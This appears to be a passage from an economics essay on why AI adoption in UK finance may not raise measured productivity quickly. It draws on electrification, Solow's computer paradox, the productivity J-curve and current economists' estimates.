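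The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and switch off one machine without stopping the others. But owners of sound old factories had little reason to scrap them, so many waited until they needed new ones. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants.

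A bank that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves its procedures alone resembles a factory that adopted electric motors but kept its shafts. More important for reading AI surveys, David's shares measured the depth of adoption, as the proportion of factory power that came from electric motors, whereas the UK regulators count firms that use any AI. A count of factories with at least one electric motor would have reached 50% earlier and been a misleading guide to when productivity would rise.

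### Computers and Solow's remark

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Economists call this the *Solow paradox*.

Productivity growth rose about eight years after the remark. US output per hour grew at about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, roughly twice the 1.5% of the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Growth slowed after about a decade, even though firms kept increasing their use of computers. If supervisors expect AI to raise productivity growth, they should therefore not assume that growth will stay high.

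Averaging the lags for electricity and computers would not produce a forecast for AI, because they are only two cases and they began in different ways. With both technologies, firms had to reorganise work before they gained much.

### How investment can hide productivity growth

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled this pattern as the *productivity J-curve*. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also invest in things such as new procedures, cleaner data and trained staff. Official statistics count the workers who do this but miss most of what they produce, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later the investment raises output, and the statistics count the extra output but not the earlier investment behind it, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

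Suppose an insurer has 1,000 staff who produce £100,000 of services each. It moves 50 of them to redesigning claims work around AI in the first year and 100 in the second. In the third year the redesign is finished, everyone returns to normal work, and output per worker is 5% higher than before.

| Year | Staff on redesign | Services sold | Measured output per worker | Uncounted redesign work | Full output per worker |
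|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £100m | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |
| 1 | 50 | £95m | £95,000 | £5m | £100,000 |
| 2 | 100 | £90m | £90,000 | £10m | £100,000 |
| 3 | 0 | £105m | £105,000 | £0 | £105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% over two years and then rises by almost 17% in one year. Full productivity rises by 5% without ever falling. The example values the redesign work at the sales the insurer gave up, which overstates its value if the redesign fails.

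Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated this uncounted investment partly from share prices, since investors value some firms well above their recorded assets. After adjusting for the investment that went with computer hardware and software, they put the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16% above the official figure. *Total factor productivity* measures output relative to all inputs, including labour, machines and buildings. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, a method based on share prices will overstate the uncounted investment.

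Another weakness of the model as a forecasting tool is that a dip in productivity looks the same whether firms are investing well or wasting money. A supervisor could tell which had happened from the insurer's third-year figures, but not from the first two years alone. The small banks that had just started internet banking in 1999 had the high costs that the model predicts, but banks that had made a mistake would have had high costs too.

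### What AI has done to measured productivity so far

Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten of the executives they surveyed had seen no effect of AI on productivity. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. American executives expected 2.25%, and executives at larger and higher-paying firms also expected larger gains.

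The national statistics are more encouraging, but economists disagree about why. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures measure extra spending, so they would be much the same if nobody had yet used the data centres productively. Furman also saw a small gain from higher productivity, but called the signs of it "debatable and not large".

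In July 2026, Furman said that US output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. AI had perhaps added half a percentage point in total, a small part of the cumulative growth of about 14%. Furman divided firms into those whose productivity had fallen because they had hired people to work out how to use AI, the majority that had not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% that had made large gains. The average could therefore hide falls at some firms and large gains at others, as the J-curve implies. Furman expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, which after a decade would leave output per worker about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been.

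Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. He has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029 (*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). If growth has averaged 2.1% so far, about 1.3% a year for the rest of the decade would be enough for him to win.

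A rise in productivity would not prove that AI caused it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effect on productivity appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflected causes that predate generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) traced most of the productivity gains since late 2022 to a few industries. Industries that used more AI grew faster, but this explained little of the overall change.

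The comparison with the 1990s is also in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve researchers pointed out that output per worker is rising while total factor productivity has hardly grown, much as happened early in the internet boom. The think tank CSIS disagrees, arguing in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their staff and equipment, and that the current figures look nothing like those of the internet era. The evidence fits a small early effect from AI better than either a large one or none, but that is a weak basis for dating the start of a boom.

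Some gains may never appear in productivity statistics. RAND notes that output figures often miss quality improvements and largely exclude free digital services. If a bank's AI assistant answers customers at midnight for no extra charge, customers benefit, but measured output may not change.

### Whether AI will shorten the delay

One argument for a shorter delay is that AI needs less new infrastructure. Electrification needed power stations, cables and new factories, whereas staff can use AI tools through computers and networks they already have. Prices are falling too. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. AI may also do some of the reorganising that held back earlier technologies, since it can rewrite old software and draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory.

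Internet banking also ran on telephone lines and computers that many customers already had, but it still took about eight years to reach half of US banks and about 12 to reach four in five. Credit scoring spread much faster among large banks once a supplier offered a ready-made model. Existing infrastructure seems to help most when a firm can buy a finished product, which is true of writing assistants but less true of systems that decide insurance claims.

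In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the delay will be long. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the spread of those products through organisations, and argue that the last step depends on how quickly people and institutions change. In safety-critical work, they expect use to trail what the technology can do by decades, because errors have serious consequences and organisations need evidence before they rely on a tool. One of their examples is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed about two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

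Both arguments can hold within a single firm. British financial firms have adopted office and coding agents quickly, which fits the first argument, but few have or plan agents that trade, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The disagreement is about how much of a sector's output depends on work where adoption is slow. A large share of a bank's staff write, check documents and maintain software, so a bank could gain sooner than a water company, whose main costs are in pipes and pumps.

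AI's rapid progress makes a delay as long as electricity's less likely, because new products every few months give firms more chances to find a profitable one. Rapid progress does less to speed up the checks that supervisors require. In finance, it is reasonable to expect gains in office work within a few years and gains from lending, claims and trading later, but there are too few past cases to predict exact dates.

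### What a saturated survey predicts

When nearly every firm uses AI, a supervisor can predict exposure with some confidence. Most customers will deal with a firm that uses AI, few firms will have yet to adopt it, and a fault at a major supplier can affect much of the sector at once. In the internet banking data, a fifth of the banks held nine tenths of the assets, so firms that use AI can hold almost all of a sector's assets long before almost all firms use it.

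A saturated survey does not predict when productivity will rise or by how much. A better guide would be the share of a firm's work that depends on AI, the nearest equivalent to David's share of factory power. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average, about 4% of a normal working week. Electric motors provided a similar share of factory power around 1900, two decades before productivity took off. The comparison is loose, because executives aren't typical staff and agents can work without anyone at the keyboard, but it suggests that a figure such as 86% can be a poor measure of how much of a firm's work depends on AI.

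The regulators could get closer to an answer by asking about results. The British government's business survey already asks about AI's effect on operating costs and productivity, and its second wave returned to the topics of the first. Supervisors also have the accounts of the firms they oversee, which other survey organisations lack. In 1999 the OCC matched its examiners' answers to banks' financial returns, which let it compare the costs of banks that were new to internet banking, banks with more experience of it and banks without it. The PRA and the FCA could do the same with AI, and repeating the match every two years would show whether firms that had reorganised their work around AI were becoming cheaper to run.
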